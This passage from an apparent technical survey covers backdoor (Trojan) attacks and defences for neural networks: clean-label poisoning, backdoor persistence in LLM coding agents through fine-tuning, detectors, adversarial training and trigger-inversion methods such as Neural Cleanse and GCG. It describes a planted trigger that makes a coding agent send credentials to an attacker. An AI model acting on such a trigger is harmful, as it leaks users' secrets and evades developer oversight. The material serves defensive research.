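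Dataset size also mattered when Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 1%. The clean-label attack's success rate stayed below 10% on datasets of up to 20,000 images (200 poisoned) but reached 92% on 50,000 images (500 poisoned). An attack that works at full scale could therefore fail in a small trial at a realistic poisoning rate.

A later attack transferred far better. Turner and colleagues had used an arbitrary pattern as the trigger. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) instead optimised the trigger on a surrogate model so that it acted as a strong feature of the target class. Such a trigger closely resembles a universal adversarial perturbation. They trained the surrogate first on a dataset that shared no classes with the victim's, then on examples of the target class. With 25 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 and standard data preparation, the attack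 succeeded 97.4% of the time. None of the other clean-label attacks they tried exceeded 6%.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three network designs as surrogate and victim, and the success rates ranged from 82% to 100%. Matching designs did not always do best. They explain that the trigger points towards the middle of the target class, and that this direction depends mainly on the class's data and less on where a particular model's boundaries lie. This fits the shared-features account. However, all three designs were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and the perturbation limit was twice the one in Schwarzschild and colleagues' standard benchmark.

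### Trojans that models inherit

A fine-tuned model starts with the weights of its base model, so it can inherit a Trojan even if its new training data are clean. Shared features are not needed. In the linear classifier with an extra input, clean fine-tuning would leave the Trojan intact, because clean data do not affect the extra input's weight. In a deep network, the Trojan and the ordinary task share weights. One step of clean training with step size $\eta$ changes the Trojan's loss $L_T$ to approximately

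$$L_T(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_T(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_T(\theta)\cdot g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the clean data. The Trojan weakens if the two gradients point in opposing directions and survives if they are unrelated or aligned.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how well Trojans in coding agents survive further training. They planted a Trojan in three open-weight models so that a comment in the code made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker. It worked on all 100 triggered test inputs. They then fine-tuned the models on clean records of coding work and trained them further with reinforcement learning. They also tested a Trojan designed to survive this training. Before release, the attacker made it stronger and reduced the conflict between the gradients. The attacker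 had records similar to the developer's data, but not the data itself.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary Trojan, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared Trojan, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in the Trojans' success rates, and the changes during reinforcement learning are too small to distinguish from chance. The success rates also depend on where the trigger appears. When it appeared at the first possible point in the session, the ordinary Trojan in the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on only 2% of inputs after both stages, and the prepared one on 42%. The results for the largest model are less worrying than they look, because planting the ordinary Trojan cut the model's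 score on a software benchmark from 33.7% to 6.7%, and a developer who compared the model with its advertised performance would have rejected it.

Survival rates also vary widely in other experiments on language models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning reduced the success of simple poisoned-data Trojans to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another, while Trojans planted by editing weights still worked 48–54% of the time. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a Trojan, triggered by the length of the input, that makes the model reveal its hidden instructions. The Trojan still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy would not have alerted the developer.

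Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student need not inherit any weights, so a Trojan has to pass through the outputs. If a student of the Trojaned linear classifier saw only its scores on clean cases, it could learn nothing about the extra input's weight. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing language-model Trojans do not reliably survive distillation on clean text. Some did survive when the trigger was made of words or word fragments that are individually common. The full trigger rarely appeared during distillation, but its separate pieces did, and they shifted the teacher's next-word probabilities, which the student was trained to match, enough to pass on the Trojan.

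### Detectors on unfamiliar models

Starting in 2020, TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested Trojan detectors on images, text and other kinds of data. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a technique that works well on image models often fails on language models, because the data and the structure of the models differ. The general approach could carry over, but the teams needed substantial work to adapt it to each new domain.

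Detectors can also fail on new Trojans within one domain. TrojAI's evaluators took detectors developed for Trojans with high success rates and tested them on models with weaker Trojans. They scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random Trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models that answer questions about a text, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. For large language models, the four best detectors had all scored 1 on the original test, but one fell to about chance on the weaker Trojans. The size of that drop is uncertain because the test included only 12 models with weaker Trojans. The drop still matters for inherited Trojans, since clean fine-tuning often leaves a Trojan weakened in this way. Some of the failures may also come from overfitting to the models used to develop the detectors.

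Fares and Nandakumar (2024), in *Attack To Defend*, built a detector that relies on the transferability of adversarial examples. They start from the hypothesis that poisoned models are more sensitive to adversarial perturbations than clean ones. The defender trains a reference model on a small clean dataset, 2% of the size of the original training set in their experiments, and uses PGD to make adversarial examples against it. The defender increases the perturbation limit until the examples fool the reference model almost every time, then feeds them to the suspect model and measures its sensitivity:

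$$S = \frac{\text{accuracy on clean inputs} - \text{accuracy on adversarial inputs}}{\text{accuracy on clean inputs}}.$$

For example, if a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 27%, $S = (0.90 - 0.27)/0.90 = 0.70$. The defender flags the model if $S$ exceeds a threshold, which was typically between 0.6 and 0.7. The defender needs only black-box access to the suspect model and doesn't need to know the trigger.

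Across seven kinds of Trojan attack and three image datasets, the detector classified 86.6–100% of models correctly and wrongly flagged at most 6.8% of clean ones. The design of the reference model made little difference. For every pairing of three convolutional designs as reference and suspect, average accuracy was 92.8–97.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.9–100% on traffic signs. To see why the method works, Fares and Nandakumar compared the neurons that responded most to a trigger with those that responded most to an adversarial perturbation. The two sets overlapped more in poisoned models than in clean ones, which suggests that adversarial examples use the pathway the Trojan created.

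These results come from favourable conditions. The models were poisoned at rates between 5% and 50%, at least 100 times the rate in the *Narcissus* experiment. Fares and Nandakumar also chose the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms, whereas a defender has to set it without knowing which models are clean. They did not test vision transformers, but they say such tests are needed.

### What a test on a surrogate can tell a defender

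Suppose the company wants to fine-tune its agent on a dataset from an outside supplier. It can train a surrogate on the data and search the surrogate for a trigger. If it finds one that does not work on a similar surrogate trained on trusted data, the dataset is probably poisoned, and other models may well learn the same trigger. Finding no trigger is weaker evidence that the dataset is clean, since the poison may work only on another design or with more data. The test is most informative if the surrogate has the same design as the agent and the company trains it on the whole dataset, prepared as it would be for the agent.

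When judging whether a model has inherited a Trojan, its ancestry matters more than its resemblance to other models. A clean result on a similar model from another developer is no evidence about the downloaded model. If someone discovers a Trojan in the base model, the company should test its own fine-tuned version with the known trigger. Even if the trigger fails in 100 independent tests, its true success rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, an agent that encountered the trigger 50 times would probably obey it at least once. If the company plants a simple Trojan in a surrogate model and fine-tuning weakens it, the company can't assume that fine-tuning would do the same to an attacker's Trojan. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, a simple Trojan had a survival rate of 20%, compared with 74% for a prepared Trojan.

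A detector's accuracy on surrogates applies to models and Trojans like the ones in the test. Fares and Nandakumar's detector was tested on image classifiers, so the company can't use those figures to estimate its accuracy on a language model. The company could make its own estimate by planting Trojans in copies of the base model, including some that work only one time in ten, and counting how many the detector finds. The false-alarm rate would be harder to measure, because the unaltered copies might already contain somebody else's Trojan.

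## Adversarial training on data that may be poisoned

A developer who trains on data from an outside supplier may not find every poisoned example. Another option is to change the training so that the model does not learn the Trojan. Adversarial training looks promising for this because it teaches a model to keep its answer when the input changes, and adding a trigger changes the input. But the results so far seem to conflict. Adversarial training kept out nearly all Trojans in some experiments and made them much easier to plant in others.

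### The minimax problem

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the average loss on the training examples small even after the worst allowed change to each one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\Delta,\, y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ its label and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed changes, as in the formula for PGD. The inner step finds the change $\Delta$ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. In practice, for each batch of images, PGD searches briefly for harmful changes, and the training algorithm then updates the weights using the changed images and their original labels.

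If a model solved this problem perfectly, no trigger or other change in $\mathcal{S}$ would alter its answer on a clean training image. However, many triggers lie outside $\mathcal{S}$, PGD finds the worst change only approximately, and the labels come from a dataset that the attacker may have altered.

The linear classifier with 1,000 ordinary inputs and one unused input shows why the size of the trigger matters. If PGD can change each input by 0.1, it can lower the score by 1 through the ordinary inputs, which turns a correct score of 0.8 into −0.2. A trigger that sets the extra input to 1 adds 5 to the score, and PGD can reduce that only to 4.5. Because PGD makes the ordinary evidence unreliable but leaves the trigger almost intact, relying on the trigger lowers the training loss more than it did without PGD.

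A trigger that sets the extra input to 0.1 adds only 0.5, and PGD can cancel all of it. A large weight on the extra input then no longer helps on poisoned examples, and it does harm on clean ones because PGD can push the extra input in the wrong direction. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the weight, whereas in ordinary training clean data don't affect it.

### Robust models that learn triggers more easily

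Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, tested clean-label Trojans by adding a small patch to the corner of correctly labelled images from the target class. They did not add the extra perturbations that Turner and colleagues had used to make such attacks work. The poisoned images made up 5% of the training set. They trained one network normally and another adversarially, limiting the adversarial change to each pixel to 0.3 for the MNIST handwritten digits, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and to 8 out of 255 for the other two datasets.

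| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

Adversarial training made the models more robust to adversarial examples, as intended. On CIFAR-10, for example, it raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 0% to 48.9%. But it also made the Trojan more successful on every dataset, and the effect persisted when less of the data was poisoned. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, adversarial training raised the Trojan's success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%.

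To explain this, Weng and colleagues plotted which pixels most affected each network's answer. The adversarially trained network relied more on high-level features that a person would notice. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which ordinary networks also use fragile features that a small change can reverse. Adversarial training makes those features useless, so the network has to rely on robust ones. A patch that appears only with the target label is a robust feature that is easy to learn.

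One of their results complicates this explanation. Adversarial training also raised the success of a trigger that they class as a non-robust feature, from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10. This trigger only removed the blue from a small region. But removing the blue can change a pixel's blue value by far more than 8, so the trigger may have been robust to PGD even if a person would barely notice it.

Robustness and vulnerability to Trojans did not always rise together, either. Adding layers designed to remove noise from a network's internal features raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 99.6% without making the network more robust. On MNIST, combining the same layers with adversarial training produced a robust network in which the Trojan succeeded only 20.8% of the time. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, suggested the narrower claim that robust models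 use different features and so tend to pick up triggers that are consistent with the class label. The experiments support that claim better than they support a general trade-off.

Still, other researchers have found similar effects. *Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports an average attack success rate of 96% for triggers planted in robust models on three image datasets. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper, cites five empirical studies, including one by Weng and colleagues, for the observation that robustness to some adversarial attacks may increase vulnerability to Trojans.

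Weng and colleagues also tested two defences that filter the training data. Both train a network on the suspect data, compare its internal activations for images in the same class, and discard the images that look suspicious. The researchers poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. With dirty labels and ordinary training, 24% of the images discarded by one filter and 100% of those discarded by the other were poisoned. With clean labels and adversarial training, these figures fell to 11% and 10%. Since 500 of the 5,000 images in the target class carried the trigger, discarding images from that class at random would have worked about as well.

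By contrast, unlearning a reconstructed trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, became more effective. For a complex trigger on CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% with dirty labels and ordinary training, and from 92.7% to 1.2% with clean labels and adversarial training. Both comparisons changed the labels and the training method at once, so they do not show how much of the difference came from adversarial training.

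### Triggers that contradict the clean data

Manoj and Blum found the opposite effect on MNIST. They added a faint X to the top left corner of digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and gave these images the target label. They set the limit for adversarial training at 0.3 too, so the trigger was one of the changes that PGD could make. With ordinary training, the Trojan succeeded about 100% of the time at every poisoning rate from 5% to 30%. Adversarial training reduced its success rate to 5% or less in nearly every case, and to at most 6% for any target digit.

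The wrong labels help explain this result. For example, the training set may contain a clean 7 labelled "7" and a 7 with an X labelled "0". Adding the X is an allowed change, so a robust model must classify the clean 7 as a 7 with or without the X, and it cannot do that and also fit the poisoned label. Clean examples outnumber poisoned ones, so the model reaches the lowest loss by fitting the clean labels instead of the poisoned ones. In the experiment with "0" as the target and 15% of the training set poisoned, the adversarially trained model's predictions differed from 17% of the training labels, compared with 2% without poisoning.

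Manoj and Blum's theory uses a measure of spare capacity called memorisation capacity. This is the largest number of separate regions of the input space that a classifier can label in any combination while still agreeing with the correct classifier on ordinary data. Under their definitions, a Trojan is possible if and only if this capacity is at least one, counting only regions that an allowed trigger can reach. If the capacity is $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ triggers at once and choose a label for each. The linear classifier with one unused input has a capacity of at least one, because it can give any label to cases that use the extra input.

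Adversarial training limits this freedom by minimising the robust loss, which Manoj and Blum define as the share of examples on which some allowed change to the input makes the classifier disagree with the label. They proved that, with enough data, a learner who can minimise this loss will probably either get a classifier that resists the trigger or see a high loss and reject the data as corrupted. They assume that the learner knows a set of changes that includes the trigger, and that no change in the set alters an input's true class.

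The MNIST experiment shows how such a warning would work. With "0" as the target, the robust loss on the training data was 9% without poison, 13% with 5% poisoned and 41% with 30% poisoned. A developer would probably notice a loss of 41% but might miss one of 13% without a clean dataset for comparison. If the increase were proportional to the poisoning rate, poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise the loss by about 0.1 percentage points, much less than the possible sampling error of about 2 points. Clean-label poison may not raise the loss at all, since a 0 with an X and the label "0" is consistent with the clean data.

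Manoj and Blum also proved that filtering and robust generalisation are nearly equivalent. Filtering means removing enough poisoned examples that adversarial training on the rest produces a robust classifier. Robust generalisation means learning a classifier from the poisoned data that resists every allowed trigger on new inputs. Someone who can filter the data can achieve robust generalisation by training on what is left. Conversely, a classifier that resists the trigger will disagree with the false labels on poisoned examples, so it can help to identify them. Filtering this way requires a learner that can tolerate twice the share of poison in the data. If these results apply, a developer cannot avoid the difficulty of filtering by choosing a different training method, because any method that succeeds could also be used to filter.

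### Training against changes that resemble the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied the types of image changes used in adversarial training. Besides the usual limited changes to each pixel's value, they tried spatial changes, which shift pixels slightly to distort the image.

For a small checkerboard patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, Gao and colleagues partly confirmed what Weng and colleagues had found. The attack success rate rose with the pixel limit and reached 100% at a limit of 12. At 16 it fell to nearly 0%, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Spatial changes also reduced success to about 0%, with clean accuracy of about 85%. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels breaks up the checkerboard. They do not explain the sudden drop at 16, a limit that seems too small to erase a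 high-contrast patch.

The results reversed when the trigger was a cartoon picture blended faintly over the whole image. Adversarial training with pixel changes limited to 4 cut the attack success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, while training with spatial changes left it at about 80%. Small changes to many pixels can mask a pattern that covers the whole image, but a slight spatial distortion does not remove it.

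| Study | Labels on poisoned images | Trigger | Changes used in training | Attack success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | Correct | Small patch | Pixel values, up to 8 of 255 | 99.9% |
| Manoj and Blum (MNIST) | Wrong | Faint X, up to 0.3 per pixel | Pixel values, up to 0.3 | 0–6% |
| Gao and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | Correct | Small patch | Pixel values, up to 12 of 255 | 100% |
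| Gao and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | Correct | Small patch | Spatial | About 0% |
| Gao and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | Wrong | Faint picture over the whole image | Pixel values, up to 4 of 255 | 4.6% |
| Gao and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | Wrong | Faint picture over the whole image | Spatial | About 80% |

The attack success rate was low when the changes used in training could cancel or distort the trigger, and high when they left it mostly intact. The effect of the labels is harder to isolate, because Weng and colleagues used both different triggers and different labels from Manoj and Blum. Correct labels cannot fully explain why adversarial training failed to stop some attacks, since Gao and colleagues stopped the same kind of clean-label patch by switching to spatial changes. Adversarial training can also fail when the labels are wrong, as the last row of the table shows.

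A defender does not know the trigger, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial changes with a pixel limit of 2. Against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, six of which used wrong labels, this hybrid reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%. On CIFAR-100, the average fell from 97.9% to 5.5%, although one trigger still worked 22.9% of the time. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.4% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.9% to 56.2% on CIFAR-100.

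Training with adversarial spatial changes reduced the checkerboard's success rate to 3.0%, compared with 45.0% for random spatial changes that lowered clean accuracy by about as much. Gao and colleagues also designed an attack against adversarial training, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is only limited evidence that the defense works, because the attack never succeeded more than 49% of the time even against ordinary training.

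Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, tested more directly whether resemblance matters by training networks on imitation triggers. They pasted small patches onto training images and kept the original labels, to teach the network to ignore such patches. The attacker placed a trigger, either a noisy checkerboard or a browser logo, on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Training with patches of random noise reduced the checkerboard's success rate from 69.9% to 29.8%, but reduced the logo's only from 79.7% to 66.1%. Patches cut from other training images reduced both rates to about 26%, and clean accuracy barely changed.

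Geiping and colleagues also used optimisation to find the worst possible patch at each step, which is closer to the minimax formula. This defence worked poorly. The attack still succeeded 62.7% of the time with the checkerboard and 79.9% with the logo, and training took about six hours instead of 17 minutes. They note that the worst patch appears difficult to find by optimisation, so training on a varied sample of realistic patches was a better defence.

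### A trigger that adversarial training did not remove

Adversarial training may not stop a Trojan even when the set of allowed changes includes the trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, studied a clean-label Trojan whose trigger was a universal adversarial perturbation that changed no pixel by more than 8 on a 255-point scale. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the Trojan's success rate only from 98.0% to 89.7% in one network design, from 90.1% to 85.8% in another and from 81.1% to 64.3% in a third.

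The first of these networks nevertheless had an accuracy of 62.2% under a PGD attack. If its trigger sends 89.7% of images to one of ten classes, no more than about 20% of images can be classified correctly with the trigger present. The PGD attack must therefore either have been limited to changes smaller than the trigger or have failed to find changes as harmful. Xu and colleagues do not give the limit for the training or the test, so it is unclear which happened. If the attack failed to find such changes, the inner step of adversarial training could have missed the trigger in the same way.

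The trigger is also unusual because it consists of features of the target class, which a network needs for its ordinary task. Xu and colleagues assume the attacker controls the training process, so the Trojan might be weaker if the attacker could only supply data. Even so, good accuracy under PGD is not evidence that a model has no Trojan.

### When to use it

Adversarial training is most useful to developers who need protection from adversarial examples anyway, since they will already have accepted lower accuracy and longer training. In one of Geiping and colleagues' experiments, ordinary adversarial training with a limit of 8 reduced clean accuracy from 92.0% to 77.8% and increased the training time from 8 to 42 minutes. A developer who is worried only about Trojans should first try to remove the poisoned data. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) presents a way to do this during training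 without a clean reference dataset. In its experiments, the method kept attack success below 2% in the worst case and preserved clean accuracy. For developers who need both kinds of protection, Abbasi and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Zhao and Wressnegger that combines adversarial training with separating suspicious data from the rest.

Whatever the reason for using adversarial training, the changes it makes to inputs should resemble the triggers that the threat model allows. For example, if an image classifier might face both stickers and faint patterns, the developer should train it with spatial changes as well as changes within a pixel limit. Before relying on the result, the developer should plant test Trojans with both correct and wrong labels, including some whose triggers lie outside the training set $\mathcal{S}$, and measure how often they work. If the test triggers still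 work, or if the threat model doesn't restrict triggers, adversarial training should not be the main defence against Trojans, and the developer will also need to search the finished model for a trigger.

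## Searching a finished model for a trigger

A defender who suspects a Trojan can look for its trigger with the same search an attacker uses to find a universal adversarial perturbation. In this method, called trigger inversion, the defender picks a possible target, takes some clean inputs, and follows the gradient until a single pattern sends nearly all of them to that target. Models without Trojans have universal perturbations too, so the defender needs something to compare the pattern with.

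In *Adversarial examples are useful too!*, Borji (2020) made adversarial examples for a suspect model with ordinary attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, averaged the images in each category and compared the averages with those from a reference model. The regions that differed could show where the trigger goes. However, people who download a model often have no clean model to compare it with. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by comparing the classes within the suspect model.

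### Neural Cleanse step by step

The defender needs the model's weights and a set of clean images. For each class $t$, the defender looks for a pattern $\Delta$, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask sets how far the pattern covers the original image $x$:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

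Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ the colour channel. Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The attacker's sticker has a mask of only zeros and ones, but the search allows values in between so that it can use gradients. It then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\theta, x', t)\big] + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}.$$

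The first term is small when the altered images receive the label $t$. The second penalises the size of the mask. During the search, the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the clean images.

The first term alone describes a universal adversarial attack with a chosen target. The penalty replaces the usual limit on how much each pixel may change, so the pattern can alter a few pixels completely, as a sticker does. In the linear classifier with an extra input, raising a case's score from −3 to above zero would require changing more than 300 ordinary inputs if each could change by up to 1. Changing the extra input alone is enough, so the penalty makes the search favour it.

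The defender repeats the search for every class and gets one mask size for each. A planted trigger should work as a shortcut into its target class, so that class should need a much smaller mask than the others.

### The outlier test

To decide what counts as "much smaller", Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. A few extreme values barely affect it. For a class with mask size $s$, the anomaly index is

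$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The test flags any class with an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median.

Suppose a model with ten classes gives mask sizes of 25, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105, 108 and 110. The median is 101. The distances from it are 76, 6, 4, 3, 1, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, and their median is 4. The class with the mask size of 25 scores 76/(1.4826 × 4), or about 12.8, and the test flags it. The class with the next smallest mask, at 95, scores 1.0.

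If the 95 were 85, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but this clean class would score 16/5.93, or about 2.7, and the test would flag it too. If the model had no Trojan and the mask of 25 were 99, the class at 85 would score about 3.1 and the defender would reject a clean model. These false alarms occur because the other nine masks are so close together that a modest difference produces a high score.

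With a threshold of 2, false alarms also become more likely as the number of classes grows. If mask sizes were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% of classes without a trigger would be flagged by chance. A clean model with ten classes would then have roughly a one-in-five chance of a false alarm.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six Trojaned models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, along with their clean counterparts. Every Trojaned model had a class with an index above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. The test flagged only the true target in four of the Trojaned models, but it also flagged one untargeted class in the fifth and 23 in the sixth, which recognised 1,283 faces. They argue that these extra flags do little harm, because the flagged classes really were easier to attack and repairing them reduced accuracy by less than 1%. That argument is reasonable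 if the user plans to repair the model anyway, but not if the aim is to establish whether a supplier was dishonest.

The recovered pattern may not match the attacker's trigger. In the four models with Trojans planted by poisoned data, it appeared in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly similar. In the digit model, its mask had a size of 12, compared with 16 for the real trigger. In the two models made with the attack of Liu, Ma and colleagues, the recovered patterns appeared elsewhere in the image and were much smaller, at 311 and 574 compared with about 3,500 for the real triggers. All the recovered patterns still activated the Trojan on more than 97.5% of images. A Trojan can therefore respond to patterns the attacker never used, which matters if the defender later tries to remove the Trojan by unlearning the recovered pattern.

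### When the trigger is not small, fixed and local

The comparison between classes works best when the trigger is small, looks the same every time, sits in one place and sends inputs from every class to a single target class, but any of these assumptions can fail.

A large trigger needs a large mask, which may not stand out. On traffic signs, the outlier test stopped working when the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues explain that innocent classes need larger masks when a model has more classes, so a larger trigger can still stand out.

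If an attacker plants triggers for many target classes, small masks are no longer outliers. Suppose five of the ten classes in the invented example were targets with masks of 24, 25, 26, 27 and 28, and the others had masks of 102, 103, 105, 108 and 110. The median would be 65 and the MAD 39.5, so the smallest mask would score only 0.7. In the traffic-sign experiments, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The searches still recovered the triggers, and every target class had a smaller mask than every other class, so a person looking at the sizes could have noticed the two groups even though the outlier test missed them.

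Some triggers work only on images from one class, so a search that uses images from every class may find no small pattern that works on all of them. The defender can instead search every pair of source and target classes. This found such a Trojan in a digit model, but the search time grows quickly with the number of classes. Searching one target in the 1,283-face model took 14.6 seconds, or 5.2 hours for all targets. At the same speed, searching its 1.6 million pairs would take about nine months on one graphics processor.

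Scanning models that detect objects within a larger scene poses the same problem, because the defender must also consider where in the scene the trigger goes. Reese and colleagues report that several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in one TrojAI test with a ten-minute limit. The scanner ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by starting with many possible locations and continuing only with the most promising. Its average accuracy was 0.94 on 594 models, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from image classification.

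The method fails for a different reason when the trigger is a filter applied to the whole image. A filter that gives a photograph an old-fashioned tint changes each pixel according to its original colour, so no fixed pattern can reproduce it, and the mask would have to cover the whole image. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) points out that inversion methods in general assume a particular way of adding the trigger to the input. It proposes searching the model's internal activations instead, where different ways of adding a trigger may have similar effects.

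Two methods from the TrojAI programme also search outside pixel space. FeatureRE relies on the tendency of inputs with a trigger to lie on a flat surface in the space of internal features, similar to the single direction that Karayalçin and colleagues found for each Trojan. It classified 93% of models correctly in tests that included image-style triggers. UNICORN searches for a transformation of the image together with the mask and the pattern. The triggers it recovered worked on an average of 95.6% of inputs across eight kinds of attack. The extra freedom in both searches probably also makes it easier to find a pattern that works in a clean model.

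### Working with little or no data

A defender may have only a few clean images, or none. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test that needs one image per class and does not depend on the size of the trigger. The test compares two kinds of adversarial attack on the same model.

For each class, the defender first looks for a universal perturbation that changes the model's answer on images from all other classes but not on images from that class. A planted trigger would have this effect on its target. The defender then attacks each of the other images separately, looking for a perturbation that moves it into the class. Finally, the defender compares the model's internal activations under the two attacks, using the cosine similarity:

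$$v_i = \frac{r(x_i^{\text{univ}})\cdot r(x_i^{\text{single}})}{\|r(x_i^{\text{univ}})\|\,\|r(x_i^{\text{single}})\|}.$$

Here $r$ is the list of activations just before the model's final layers, and the two inputs are the same image after the universal attack and after the individual attack. If the class is a Trojan's target, both attacks should exploit the planted shortcut and produce similar activations. In a clean model, the individual attacks have no shortcut in common, so the similarity should be lower. Fares and Nandakumar later built their detector on a related effect.

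A defender with no images can start from random noise and alter it to activate the model's internal neurons as strongly as possible. The search can focus on the neurons that respond most. In a Trojaned model, this tends to recreate the trigger and raise the target class's score far above the others. Both tests had an average AUC of 0.99 across three network designs and three image datasets. The triggers were mostly simple shapes and watermarks, so this result may not apply to subtler ones.

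The more recent *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) restricts the search in another way. It generates candidate triggers with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, guided by the suspect classifier. It also needs no clean data, and its accuracy on a standard collection of Trojaned models was up to 7.1% higher than that of alternative methods.

### From pixels to words

Pixel values can change gradually, so the search can follow the gradient in small steps. Text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, but most points between embeddings do not correspond to any token.

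One solution is to search among mixtures of tokens and then force the mixture towards a single token. DBS, a method that Reese and colleagues describe, represents each position in the trigger by

$$e = \sum_{v} w_v e_v, \qquad w_v = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}.$$

Here $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, and the search adjusts the numbers $z_v$. At a high temperature $T$, many tokens share the weight and the loss changes smoothly. Lowering $T$ shifts nearly all the weight to one token, but makes the loss so uneven that the search easily gets stuck. DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it in stages.

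PICCOLO, a related method, also searches among mixtures, but it looks for likely trigger words rather than the exact trigger. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. Its AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers, roughly half of them Trojaned.

Greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG, works with real tokens throughout. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as an adversarial attack on chat models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. To replace token $u$ with token $v$ at position $i$, it estimates the change in loss as

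$$L_{v} - L_{u} \approx (e_v - e_u)\cdot \nabla_{e_i} L.$$

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is rough, because two embeddings may be far apart and the loss can curve between them. GCG therefore uses it only to shortlist replacements for each position. It then runs the model on a random sample of these replacements, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats.

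For example, a ten-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 320,000 single-token replacements at each step. A shortlist of 256 candidates per position reduces this to 2,560, of which the search might test 500. The defender adds up the loss over many prompts to find a trigger rather than a phrase that works on only one prompt.

Some words change a model's answer because of their ordinary meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards calling a review positive. A search may report such words as triggers, so the paper excludes words that are ordinarily strongly associated with the suspected target.

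Token searches are also poorly suited to triggers that consist of a writing style or a sentence structure. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to propose descriptions of possible triggers, apply them to clean text, and improve them according to the victim model's response. They tested the method on small text classifiers, with rare words, fixed sentences, biblical style and a grammatical template as triggers. Retraining on correctly labeled text containing the generated triggers lowered the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%, which suggests that many of the generated triggers resembled the real ones. However, the method starts from the poisoned training data, so it would not help someone who has only the finished model.

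### Searching for the target instead of the trigger
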